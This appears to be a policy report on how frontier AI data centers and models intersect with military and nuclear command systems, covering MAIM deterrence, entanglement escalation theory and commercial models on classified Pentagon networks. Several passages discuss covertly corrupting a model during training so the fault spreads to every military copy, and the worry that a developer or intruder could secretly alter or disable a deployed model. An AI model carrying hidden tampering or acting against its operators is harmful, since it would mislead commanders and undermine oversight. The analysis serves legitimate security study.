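# Entanglement of AI Compute with Military and Nuclear Command Systems

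## What does it mean for AI computing to be entangled with nuclear forces?

In nuclear strategy, entanglement means that nuclear and non-nuclear functions share systems, sites or support, so that an attack on one affects the other. The usual examples are satellites and radars. The American early-warning network watches for conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so an enemy who disabled it to win a conventional battle would also remove part of America's warning of a nuclear attack. A newer question is whether the computing behind frontier AI (the most capable current AI systems) has become entangled in the same way. Companies build most of it for civilian customers, but armed forces and intelligence agencies are customers too.

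Suppose two nuclear-armed states are competing to build advanced AI, and the one that is behind concludes that its rival is a few months from a model that would give the rival a lasting military advantage. It fires missiles at the campus where the rival is training that model. It wants only to delay the model, and says so within the hour. But the rival's armed forces had rented part of the campus to run an older model, which analysts used to sort satellite images for signs of troop and missile movements. The strike stops that work along with the training run. The rival's commanders must now judge whether the attacker only wanted to slow down a model or is blinding them before a larger attack, in which case they have very little time to respond.

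The scenario is hypothetical, but data centers have been attacked. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, and Iranian state media claimed that the one in Bahrain was targeted because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*. In the scenario above, by contrast, the attacker either doesn't know about the military connection or doesn't care.

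How dangerous the scenario is depends mostly on what the lost machines were doing. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the same question about attacks on AI infrastructure and ties the answer to how integral the AI is to the victim's military capabilities. Losing machines that sort satellite images would be less dangerous than losing machines that command nuclear weapons.

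### What NC3 does

Every nuclear-armed state needs a way to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send that decision to the people who hold them. The sensors, communication links, people and procedures that do this are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. A state's strategic forces are its long-range nuclear weapons and the warning and command systems they depend on.

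*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the American system as a "system of systems" with more than 250 components. Satellites detect the infrared glow of a missile within minutes of liftoff. Radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, the United Kingdom and Greenland then track it through the middle of its flight. An intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes, so the decision and any orders have to fit into the time that remains. The President makes the decision, supported around the clock by a command center inside the Pentagon. Orders go out as "emergency action messages" to missile silos, bombers and submarines, over secure phone lines, undersea cables, satellites and aircraft that serve as flying command posts.

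American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* also lists: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction (carrying out or calling off orders, and preventing unauthorized use) and force management (the training, deployment and upkeep of nuclear units). Situation monitoring draws on sensor data, field commanders' assessments, classified intelligence and open sources, so it is where ordinary military intelligence and nuclear command come closest. An AI system that reads images or summarizes reports would probably enter there first.

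Officials hold the whole system to a rule they call "always/never". The weapons must always work when the President orders their use, in any conditions, and must never work otherwise. Entanglement strains the "always" half. Leaders who fear they are about to lose their early warning or their links to the weapons may feel pressure to act before they lose them completely. The nuclear scholar James Acton has described several ways this can happen.

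The nuclear command system's communications network already relies on both government and commercial infrastructure. Cortino and Murphy warn that the Pentagon's upgrades depend increasingly on internet-like networks and digital services that may be unproven under attack. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* lists entanglement and network complexity among the factors that make inadvertent escalation more likely, meaning that an attacker's deliberate acts escalate a conflict when the attacker did not intend them to.

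### What a frontier data center does

A data center is a building full of servers with its own heavy-duty power and cooling. The ones that matter for frontier AI do two different jobs.

To train an AI model, engineers start with a very large set of more or less random numbers, the model's weights. A cluster of chips adjusts them over weeks or months until the model predicts its training data well. The chips have to work together closely, so companies pack them into one place. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, by two scholars at the US Naval War College, describes clusters of over 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and projects that a single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city. One rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary servers.

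Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. It takes roughly half the power of a training facility, according to the same article, and can happen in many places at once, often far from where the model was trained.

Training an AI model produces a file of weights, which is then used to run the model. Engineers can copy that file to another building, another country or a classified network. They also save copies of an unfinished model at intervals during training. A developer that keeps those copies elsewhere would lose machines and time in an attack, but could resume training if it found another cluster of the right size. Destroying chips therefore delays the developer. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes a quantitative model in which even extensive attacks on computing alone set either country back by roughly one to five years. This estimate comes from a single model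 and depends on assumptions about how fast a state can rebuild, but the general conclusion that such attacks cause delay seems hard to dispute.

### Why anyone would strike one

Some of the reasons to attack data centers are old. Data centers are large, fixed and expensive, they depend on local power and water, and an outage can harm many organizations. In a war, an enemy might hit them to inflict losses or to weaken an army that uses them. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares them with the airfields, silos and supporting facilities on Cold War target lists, and expects data centers that train and serve military capabilities to become plausible targets in the same way. It adds that some operations would have economic aims, such as degrading a rival's work on quantum technology or materials.

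The newer reason is prevention. Its best-known statement is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a rival that builds it and keeps control of it may gain a "strategic monopoly on power", able to cancel out other states' nuclear deterrents, while a rival that loses control of it endangers everyone. Because both outcomes threaten a state's survival, they argue, states will sabotage the project before either can happen, and because every power can expect this, none will dare make an open bid for dominance.

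They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They present it as a description of the situation that superpowers are already in, more than as a policy for anyone to adopt. The attacks on AI projects that they have in mind climb a ladder:

1. Espionage against a rival's developers and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage that quietly degrades a training run, so that the finished model disappoints.
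3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that feed them.
4. Physical ("kinetic") attacks on the same data centers and power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks are "likely unnecessary" because less escalatory steps should be enough. They also doubt that a state could protect its AI projects by building underground, which would take three to five times as long as building a standard data center, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave the project vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt several parts of the theory, but people still discuss the possibility that one government might attack another's AI projects, apart from whether the threat would deter anyone.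 *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks). Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. TechRadar quotes that passage in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, a headline much more bellicose than the recommendation.

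The MAIM proposal calls for rivals to agree on an escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes a maiming attack for something worse. It also suggests inspections that would spare data centers that only run consumer services. Its chapter on deterrence does not discuss data centers that serve a rival's army. Yet the same paper states that "carefully integrating AI into command and control is increasingly essential" for military strength. A government that followed both parts of this advice would threaten its rival's AI infrastructure while tying its own more closely to its armed forces, and would have to expect its rival to do the same.

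### Ways of sharing

FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), like much writing on the subject, calls data centers dual-use, meaning that they serve both military and civilian purposes. The term covers arrangements that a bomb would affect in very different ways.

The simplest form of entanglement is a shared site, where one building, campus or power supply serves both military and civilian computing. A strike on the site affects both at once. Separate fences do not help if both sides draw power from one substation. How long the military side stays offline depends on its backup generators and on whether it keeps a second copy of the system running elsewhere.

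Perhaps more often, the armed forces share a provider, renting computing from a company that also serves banks and AI developers. The Pentagon does this through its commercial cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Military work may run in a different building from the one an attacker hits, and cloud companies design their services to move work around a failed site, so the immediate loss could be anything from serious to unnoticeable. Even before an attack, sharing a provider affects which sites an attacker thinks it can justify hitting. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that once armed forces keep their data and AI models with a commercial cloud company, an attacker has a more plausible case for hitting the civilian facilities too. *Clouds of war*, from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, asks whether states should keep military and civilian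 computing physically separate.

Chips are a looser connection. A GPU that trains a chatbot this month can process drone footage next month, so a country's civilian chips are also a military reserve, even if the armed forces don't use them today. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* makes the related point that a government could make up much of the damage to its AI program by nationalizing the computing that survives. A strike on chips that are doing no military work wouldn't weaken the armed forces that day, but it would reduce the computing they could use in a long war.

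When a model is shared, a company trains it on civilian machines and the armed forces run a copy on their own. Bombing the training campus would leave that copy working, though the military would lose fixes and updates over the following months. But if someone covertly corrupts the model during training and nobody notices, the fault can spread with the weights to every military copy without any physical damage. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* rates cyberattacks that exploit trust in data to degrade decision-making as the most dangerous kind for escalation, which suggests that the covert steps on the MAIM ladder are not automatically safer than the overt ones.

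Last, a military may depend on the next model, which has not been built yet. A preventive strike always affects this kind of dependence, because its purpose is to stop that model from being built. No working system fails, but months or years later the military lacks a capability it expected to have. This could still affect nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might one day locate submarines and mobile missile launchers. A state that was counting on its own AI to keep those weapons hidden could see the loss of a training campus as a slow threat to its deterrent. It would have time to negotiate, though, which it might not have if a strike blanked the screens in a warning center.

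### The claim, premise by premise

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the MAIM argument as three claims leading to two conclusions, which makes it easier to see where people disagree. It helps to break down the worry about entanglement in the same way.

1. A state might attack the computing on which a rival develops frontier AI, with no aim beyond slowing that development.
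2. Some of the same computing also supports the rival's armed forces.
3. Some of that military support reaches the rival's strategic forces, for instance by feeding missile warning, nuclear planning or the passing of orders.
4. The attack would interrupt that support at once, or the rival's leaders would fear that it was about to.
5. In the time available, those leaders could not tell an attack on AI development from the opening of an attack on their strategic forces.
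6. Leaders who believe that their strategic forces are under attack come under pressure to ready nuclear weapons, or to use them before they lose the ability.

Therefore a strike that aims only to slow a rival's AI could bring on a nuclear escalation that the attacker never intended.

Premise 1 is a forecast about policy. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are factual claims that contracts, site plans and network diagrams could confirm or refute today, although governments keep many of those documents secret and the answers change as new campuses open. Premises 5 and 6 are about how frightened people reason with bad information. No document can settle them in advance, so the evidence has to come from nuclear history and from cases similar to this one.

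The argument needs all six premises, and premise 3 looks like the hardest to establish. *Data Center Warfare*, *Bombing Clouds* and most other writing on strikes against AI computing focus on conventional military use. There are hints of a nuclear link. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. The strategy relies on AI to "make sense" of incoming data, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. But a plan to join the two systems doesn't establish that any nuclear function runs on machines that a company also uses for frontier AI. If premise 3 fails, the argument still supports the narrower conclusion that the strike could start or widen a conventional war between nuclear powers, with whatever nuclear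 risk such a war carries.

A second difficulty is that a strike on a campus inside a nuclear power's territory would be grave whatever the campus did. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, the response to the CNAS report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treats the data centers as civilian infrastructure and doesn't mention any military work in them. It bases its warning on the fact that both countries are nuclear powers. So entanglement has to add something to a danger that exists without it, and it could do that by giving the victim a specific reason to think that its nuclear forces are the target.

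The two sides would also lack different information. The attacker may not know what else the campus does. The victim can find that out, though perhaps not in the first half hour, when a president or general may not know which military jobs were running in which building. The victim cannot look up the attacker's intention.

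## How can a conventional attack lead to nuclear use that nobody planned?

Nuclear strategists worried about misread attacks long before data centers became plausible military targets. *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen, 1982) examines a hypothetical war between NATO and the Soviet Union on the alliance's northern flank, where the Soviet navy kept many of its nuclear missile submarines in the same seas as its attack submarines. NATO would want to sink the attack submarines to protect its shipping, but it might well sink missile submarines too. Soviet leaders would then see their nuclear forces shrink in a war that both sides still called conventional.

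A decade later, in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), Posen applied the argument to land, naval and air warfare. In his account, the pressure to escalate grows out of ordinary conventional fighting, rather than a technical accident or a government's deliberate choice to fight a nuclear war. He thought the damaged side might respond with anything from a single demonstrative nuclear shot to a full-scale attack on its opponent's nuclear forces.

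Much of the concern has since shifted from the weapons to the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, notes that during the Cold War a country generally needed nuclear weapons to destroy its rival's warning and command systems. Precise conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyberattacks can now threaten them too. Acton (2019), in *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?*, traces the word "entanglement" to the political scientist John Steinbruner, who noted in 2000 that Russia's early-warning radars would be close to any fighting in Central Europe, so even a minor conflict could damage them.

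In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), Acton gives several reasons why the problem is getting worse. Armed forces increasingly use the same communications for nuclear and conventional operations, the United States cut its backups after the Cold War to save money, and American, Russian and Chinese war plans all envision attacks on an enemy's command systems. He uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike with a purely conventional purpose on a dual-use system, meaning one with both nuclear and conventional roles.

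A system can also become entangled without its owner changing anything. If the United States deploys long-range hypersonic gliders with conventional warheads, Russia's early-warning satellites will be among the best means of detecting them. The United States would then have a reason to attack those satellites in a conventional war, even if they had played no part in one before.

### How Russian and Chinese specialists see it

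Almost all the scholars in this debate were American until 2017, when the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017). In it, Russian and Chinese teams recruited by Carnegie assess the danger and report how far strategists in their own countries agree with them.

Alexey Arbatov, the retired general Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, who made up the Russian team, think that even a local war could escalate rapidly and unintentionally into a global nuclear one. Russia keeps its strategic bombers and submarines at the same bases as ordinary aircraft and ships, for economic and administrative reasons, so an attack on the ordinary forces could destroy the strategic ones. The team thinks early-warning satellites would probably survive a conventional war untouched, but is not sure. It reports that most Russian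 strategists underestimate the risk of unintended escalation because they assume that a decision to use nuclear weapons would be rational and deliberate. The team cites the Cuban Missile Crisis against that assumption, because neither side wanted war and, in the team's view, only luck prevented catastrophe.

Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who wrote the Chinese chapter, also call the risk real and growing, though somewhat less serious than many foreigners believe. They describe Chinese strategists who have little experience of nuclear crises and almost complete faith in China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Some Chinese experts suspect that Americans talk about escalation to discredit China's military modernization. Others have argued that China should consider destroying American early-warning satellites in a conventional war so that its regional missiles can reach their targets.

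Zhao and Li's most useful example is THAAD, an American missile-defense system in South Korea. The United States says the system is meant to stop North Korean missiles, but Chinese experts have concluded that it is aimed at China. If China attacked it during a war, Chinese leaders would expect the United States to find the strike understandable, but the United States would probably find it extremely provocative. In his closing chapter, Acton concludes that leaders who think inadvertent escalation is improbable do less to prevent it in peacetime and are more likely to read an ambiguous event as deliberate in wartime.

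### Three mechanisms

Until the mid-1980s, American early-warning satellites only detected launches of nuclear-armed missiles. They now also help missile defenses find conventional ballistic missiles, as Acton writes in a passage quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. In 2018 Acton counted only six satellites that the United States would depend on to detect a nuclear attack once it retired its older systems, plus four for communicating with its nuclear forces, with a handful of ground sites and aircraft as backup. The American general in charge of military space operations acknowledged in 2014 that losing even one early-warning satellite could end continuous monitoring of all potential launches.

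*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) identifies three ways an attack on such systems could lead to nuclear escalation. Acton coined the terms for two of them. The third, crisis instability, is the older idea of pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them or the links to them. A companion paper, *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018), treats crisis instability mainly as a Russian and Chinese problem, because the United States is unlikely for now to fear that either country could disarm it.

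Suppose that the United States, in a conventional war, attacks Russia's early-warning satellites to stop them from detecting American conventional missiles. Russia also loses some of its warning of a nuclear attack. It might respond by beginning the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles, so that it could fire them at very short notice. Under standard procedures, it would still not fire them until its ground radars confirmed an attack or were destroyed. But if the United States then struck a radar with a conventional weapon, Russia could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack.

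Russia could also respond by dispersing its mobile missiles, putting bombers on alert or issuing nuclear threats. China might disperse its mobile missiles even if it meant to keep its no-first-use pledge. Washington could mistake any of these steps for preparations to strike. Acton and colleagues think that, in the most extreme case, Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping.

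"Misinterpreted warning" works differently, because the victim need not fear for its weapons at all. It only has to misjudge what the attacker plans to do next. With the United States as the victim, the steps are:

1. In a regional war, China or Russia fires conventional ballistic missiles at American or allied bases.
2. American defenses, which the early-warning satellites have alerted, shoot many of them down.
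3. To get more missiles through, the attacker disables some of the satellites with non-nuclear weapons.
4. The United States loses part of its ability to detect a nuclear attack on its own territory.
5. Officials in Washington conclude that this was the purpose, and that a nuclear attack is coming.
6. They threaten nuclear use, or bomb the anti-satellite weapons, perhaps deeper inside the attacker's territory than they had struck before.

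At step 6, the other side is puzzled too, because it considered the war conventional and its opponent has responded by threatening to use nuclear weapons or striking deep in its homeland.

American nuclear strategy includes plans to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before they are launched and intercepting the rest. Finding mobile missiles in time takes very good sensors and communications, many of them dual-use. If an enemy starts to destroy those systems in a conventional war, officials may worry that the plan will be useless if the war later turns nuclear. They might then act while it could still work, before this "damage-limitation window" closes, even if they don't believe that a nuclear attack is imminent.

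Acton thinks American damage-limitation attacks on Russia or China would almost certainly fail, so the window that officials fear losing hardly exists. In a preface he added after publication, he argues that leaders may not fully understand this and may be reluctant to give up an option their own military has planned for. That seems plausible, but it makes this mechanism depend on what a few people believe about classified war plans, and outsiders can't check those beliefs.

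In cyber operations, code planted to collect intelligence can look like code planted to do damage, so a victim who finds it inside a warning system may assume the worst before anything has broken. The Russian team thought that nuclear command networks were probably too isolated for hackers to reach. According to the chapter that the Carnegie Endowment (2017) put online, the radio channels that control early-warning satellites are an easier target, and an intruder could use them to create a false alarm.

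### What governments threaten

Governments have said publicly that some non-nuclear attacks could bring a nuclear response. In its February 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy, the first Trump administration threatened to consider using nuclear weapons after non-nuclear attacks on American nuclear "command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". As far as Acton knew, the United States had never said this explicitly before.

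He thought the threat was a mistake. Because the satellites also do conventional work, an enemy could have a conventional reason to attack them. The threat would make some sense if they did only nuclear work, since an enemy would then attack them only to prepare for nuclear war. The attack would almost certainly kill nobody, while a nuclear response could start a war that kills tens or hundreds of millions. Russia or China might therefore conclude that the threat is a bluff and attack anyway, and the president would have to choose between backing down and mass slaughter. The Biden administration's 2022 review was more general. It reserved nuclear use for extreme circumstances but kept a role for nuclear weapons in deterring some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

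Russia's policy is more specific. Its 2020 version listed, among the conditions for nuclear use, an attack on critical government or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The version Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 kept that condition and loosened another. A conventional attack now qualifies if it creates a critical threat to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, whereas the 2020 version required a threat to the state's existence. The 2024 version also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both.

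Such statements can help by warning attackers. Benjamin Bahney and Anna Péczeli of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory point out that the officials who approve an attack on a radar or satellite may not know that it also has a nuclear role. Their paper, *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, suggests a vaguer formula than the 2018 one, in which a state calls its dual-use warning and communication systems part of its nuclear support system and says it would respond to attacks on them accordingly. That would warn an attacker without committing the state to a wildly disproportionate response.

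### Why critics doubt it

Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council make the most direct criticism of the theory in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021). They argue that writers on entanglement describe "pressures" and "spirals" without explaining why a leader would order a nuclear attack. They think the theory rests on "use it or lose it", which they call a false dilemma because a leader who fears losing nuclear weapons can instead negotiate, surrender, retaliate conventionally, attack in space or cyberspace, send submarines to sea, disperse missiles or put bombers on alert.

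Firing first, by contrast, would be close to the worst choice available. If the opponent has forces that can survive the attack and retaliate, the frightened state would provoke the nuclear strike it was trying to avoid. Kroenig and Massa also see a contradiction with ordinary deterrence theory, which holds that such forces reliably deter a nuclear attack. It's hard to see why they would stop doing so just when a leader is frightened of them.

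This is a good argument against the crudest version of the theory, but it leaves much of Acton's version unanswered. Several of the safer options on Kroenig and Massa's list, such as dispersing missiles or putting bombers on alert, are steps that Acton and colleagues expect the other side to mistake for preparations to attack. Acton's scenarios mostly move through alerts, threats and further conventional strikes before anyone decides to launch a nuclear weapon, if anyone does. Kroenig and Massa accept that alerts, or giving junior commanders the authority to launch, could raise the risk of an accident, and they say this may deserve further study. The disagreement is then largely over how dangerous a nuclear alert is during a war.

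One practical objection is that an attack can happen too quickly for a nuclear response. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometers an hour that radar detects 100 kilometers away arrives in six minutes, which is too short to identify it, tell the leadership and launch a nuclear weapon. This eases fears about an approaching aircraft, but it applies much less to a dead satellite. The loss of a satellite sets no such deadline, and the country that lost it may spend hours or days wondering what the loss meant.

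Kroenig and Massa also argue that entanglement may even be stabilizing. Dual-use weapons give an attacker more targets to destroy, which makes a disarming strike harder, and a state whose forces are eroding might seek peace. Enemy leaders who fear escalation may also leave dual-use systems alone. They would do so only if they believed the theory that Kroenig and Massa reject, as the two more or less acknowledge.

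Bahney and Péczeli agree that the major powers have used and threatened dual-use weapons for decades without nuclear escalation, and they don't think shared bases are the main danger either. But they call threats to dual-use command and warning systems the key driver of miscalculation. Hacking or jamming these systems is tempting early in a crisis because such attacks can be reversible, cause no casualties and stay out of public view. People sometimes cite the two papers together as sceptical, but the papers disagree about the kind of target Acton worries about most.

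The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued in a 2017 article, which Kroenig and Massa quote at length, that if American attacks appeared to be wearing down China's nuclear forces, its leaders might see limited nuclear escalation as their "least bad option". Kroenig and Massa answer that China has a no-first-use policy, that its operational units don't routinely hold warheads, and that its command system prioritizes preventing unauthorized use, a point they take from the scholar Fiona Cunningham. They add that a Chinese leader could keep fighting conventionally while hiding mobile missiles in tunnels.

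Some of those facts may be going out of date. Bahney and Péczeli describe a rapid expansion of China's missile silos and a shift, already under way, towards launching on warning of an attack. Kroenig and Massa, looking at similar evidence in the same year, thought it did not clearly show such a shift. If the shift is happening, it strengthens the case for worry, because a state that plans to launch before the enemy's missiles land needs its warning radars at all times, while one that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating can do without them for a while. Acton warned in 2019 that a Chinese move in this direction would make American attacks on its dual-use warning systems much more dangerous.

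### Wars that came close to testing it

Kroenig and Massa's historical cases mostly involve dual-use aircraft and missiles. American bombers with cameras flew over the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet fighters sometimes shot them down. India used its nuclear-capable Mirage jets against Pakistani forces in 1999 and again in later clashes. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition wrecked Iraq's command system, and Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. That case is the closest to a blinding attack, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa say there has been no large war between nuclear powers to test the theory.

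The war in Ukraine has since produced closer cases. In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and within days another drone targeted a second radar near Orsk, close to the border with Kazakhstan. Both radars belong to the network that warns Moscow of ballistic missiles. According to press reports, a Ukrainian official said Russia was using them to monitor Ukrainian drones and missiles. American officials doubted that and told Kyiv they were concerned. The attacks fit Acton's idea of an incidental attack almost exactly, including the disagreement over the targets' purpose.

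On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked the weapons themselves. Small drones launched from trucks near air bases, including one in Siberia, hit strategic bombers that Russia had been using to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which perhaps 10 were destroyed. Russia responded with heavy conventional attacks.

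Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack, although its published policy at the time of each listed strikes on sites that support a nuclear response as grounds for nuclear use. This counts against any claim that damaging a nuclear power's radar or bombers leads directly to escalation. It also suggests that leaders treat such statements as permitting escalation without requiring it.

The Ukrainian case is weaker evidence about a war between nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow. The radars faced south, away from the usual path of American missiles, and Russia still had its missile silos and submarines after the bomber attack. If the United States had attacked the same radars during a war with Russia, Moscow would have found it much harder to judge whether a nuclear strike was coming.

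There are also few cases. If each incident of this sort carried an alarming one-in-ten chance of nuclear use, five independent incidents would still all pass without nuclear use about 59 percent of the time. The absence of nuclear use does not show whether forces went on alert. Governments rarely disclose alerts, and Acton expects most of the trouble to start with them.

### The conditions the argument needs

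Six things have to be true for a conventional attack to cause nuclear escalation in the way Acton describes. They would also have to be true of an attack on AI computing, so some of them match the premises of the argument that such an attack could cause nuclear escalation.

1. **The target serves a strategic function.** American early-warning satellites clearly do.
2. **Its loss degrades warning, decision or retaliation.** Backups matter here. Acton suggests placing 20 or 30 small warning sensors on other satellites, so that the system could lose several and still work.
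3. **The victim notices.** Bahney and Péczeli expect militaries in a crisis to watch closely for any sign of attack on their nuclear forces and the systems behind them. Some effects may still be obscure, and an unnoticed loss causes no alarm.
4. **The victim cannot tell that the aim is limited.** Russia could probably tell in 2024, because it knew who was attacking and what Ukraine was capable of.
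5. **The attacker misjudges the effect.** Its planners may not know about the target's nuclear job, or may know and expect the victim to see their purpose. An attacker who foresees the alarm and goes ahead is gambling, which is a different problem and needs a different remedy.
6. **Alerting or using nuclear forces seems to help.** Kroenig and Massa make a strong case that using them rarely would. Alerting them is a much easier decision, since it can protect the weapons and costs little at first, and the attacker then has to work out what the alert means.

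## What do frontier AI models do on classified military networks?

A strike on AI computing would cause the kind of alarm Acton describes only if the victim's strategic forces needed that computing. Commercial AI models have done military work on the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks since 2024, and American officials have publicly confirmed that the models help with intelligence, targeting and planning. There is much less public evidence that they have a nuclear role.

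### From one supplier to several

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on classified military networks. American intelligence and defense agencies have used it since 2024, and the Pentagon has had its own versions, called Claude Gov, since March 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between the company and the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon also hired Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, put the four companies' contracts at up to $200 million each.

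The newcomers reached the classified networks later. In February 2026, Claude was still the only major chatbot available there, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was pressing the other companies to offer their models at every classification level.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies covering its secret and top-secret networks. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and the start-up Reflection AI. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also run the cloud services that host other companies' models. Nvidia offers its Nemotron models, which the Pentagon can inspect and modify, and Reflection had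 not yet released a model. Newer suppliers said the military had cut the time needed to bring a product onto these networks from 18 months or more to under three months, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*.

By September, military users of the Pentagon's main targeting software had access to ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Google also has a deal for classified work, but officials have said less publicly about what its model, Gemini, does there.

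GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, is a separate service. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, and Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini there on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). An outage would slow a lot of office work but would be unlikely to make anyone in Washington think a war was coming.

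### How a model gets onto a classified network

Putting a trained model on a classified network is mostly a matter of copying its weights and testing it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out how this works for Claude:

1. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test its security. Evaluators also give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people.
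3. If the Pentagon approves the model, it runs on the classified network, often inside another company's software.
4. When Anthropic has a better model, the process starts again, because engineers can't update a trained model in the way they update ordinary software.

The most important of these host programs is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and battlefield data for analysts and commanders.

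After the handover, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or turn it off. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the scoring cannot block anything. The company's limits on how the military may use Claude are only contractual. Grok is presumably deployed in a similar way, though officials have not described it in the same detail.

The military's copies would therefore survive an attack on the training campus. To stop them, an attacker would have to hit the machines that run them, which may be in a commercial cloud company's data center or somewhere else.

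The government was slow to accept that Anthropic had no control over the copies. In a memo of March 2, 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model during a military operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government later abandoned the claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. But the government still worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it. Whether or not that was fair to Anthropic, a foreign intelligence service that broke into the training machines could do the same, and the Pentagon would have to catch the alteration in testing.

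### What the military has said about the work

Official descriptions of what the models do are short. Harris and Cho list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's reported uses. Anthropic's rules allowed its Pentagon customers to use its models to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. TechSpot reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro earlier in 2026. It's unclear from these accounts whether the models summarized reports, suggested targets or did something more routine.

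The most detailed official statement about this work came out of a dispute over air pollution. xAI trains and runs Grok at its Colossus data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee, and generates power for them with gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and a subsidiary, alleging that they had installed 27 turbines without the permits required by the Clean Air Act. The NAACP asked for penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*.

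On June 15 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds. It filed the motion with a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. Air Force Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) describes the declaration at length.

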